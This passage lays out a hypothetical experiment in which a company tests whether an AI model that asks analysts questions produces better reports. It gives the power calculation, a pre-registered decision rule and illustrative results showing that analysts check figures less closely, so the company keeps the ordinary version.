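Simulated analysts first go through all the briefs to test whether the tasks work and whether the asking version asks more questions. Then 96 analysts, some of them freelancers, each write four reports on different briefs, two with each version, in random order. Every brief produces 16 reports, eight with each version. If the earlier assumptions hold, the experiment has an 82 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 5 percentage points, or one extra correct point per report. With 24 analysts, it could reliably detect only improvements of about 9 percentage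 points or more.

The main measure is the share of the 20 points that are correct, scored by graders who don't know which version the analyst used. The company also records the analyst's time and the share of changed figures that the analyst corrects. Two people code a sample of the conversations for necessary questions, unnecessary questions and repairs, and report their agreement as κ. These counts help explain the result but don't determine it. The assistant also writes each report alone so that the company can calculate synergy.

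Before the first session, the company writes down its decision rule. It will adopt the asking version if all three of these conditions hold:

- The 95 percent interval for the difference in correct points is entirely above zero.
- The analyst's average time per report rises by no more than 15 minutes.
- The 95 percent interval for the share of changed figures corrected rules out a drop of more than 10 percentage points.

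If the interval for correct points includes zero, the company keeps the ordinary version. If the whole interval is also below 5 percentage points, the company concludes that questions bring no worthwhile benefit. Otherwise, the experiment was too small to tell.

Suppose these are the results:

| Measure | Ordinary version | Asking version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points correct | 68% | 74% | +6 (3 to 9) |
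| Analyst's time per report | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | +6 (1 to 11) |
| Changed figures corrected | 61% | 54% | −7 (−14 to 0) |
| Necessary questions per report | 0.4 | 2.1 | |
| Unnecessary questions per report | 0.1 | 0.6 | |

The reports are better and the extra time is acceptable, but the third condition fails because the share of changed figures that analysts correct may be as much as 14 percentage points lower. The 6-point improvement doesn't reflect this, since the company removed those errors before grading. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people may check an answer less closely after the assistant has asked them about it.

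The company therefore doesn't adopt this version or loosen the 10-point limit after seeing the results. It could have the assistant end each draft with a list of the figures it couldn't confirm, and test that version on new briefs with analysts who haven't taken part before.
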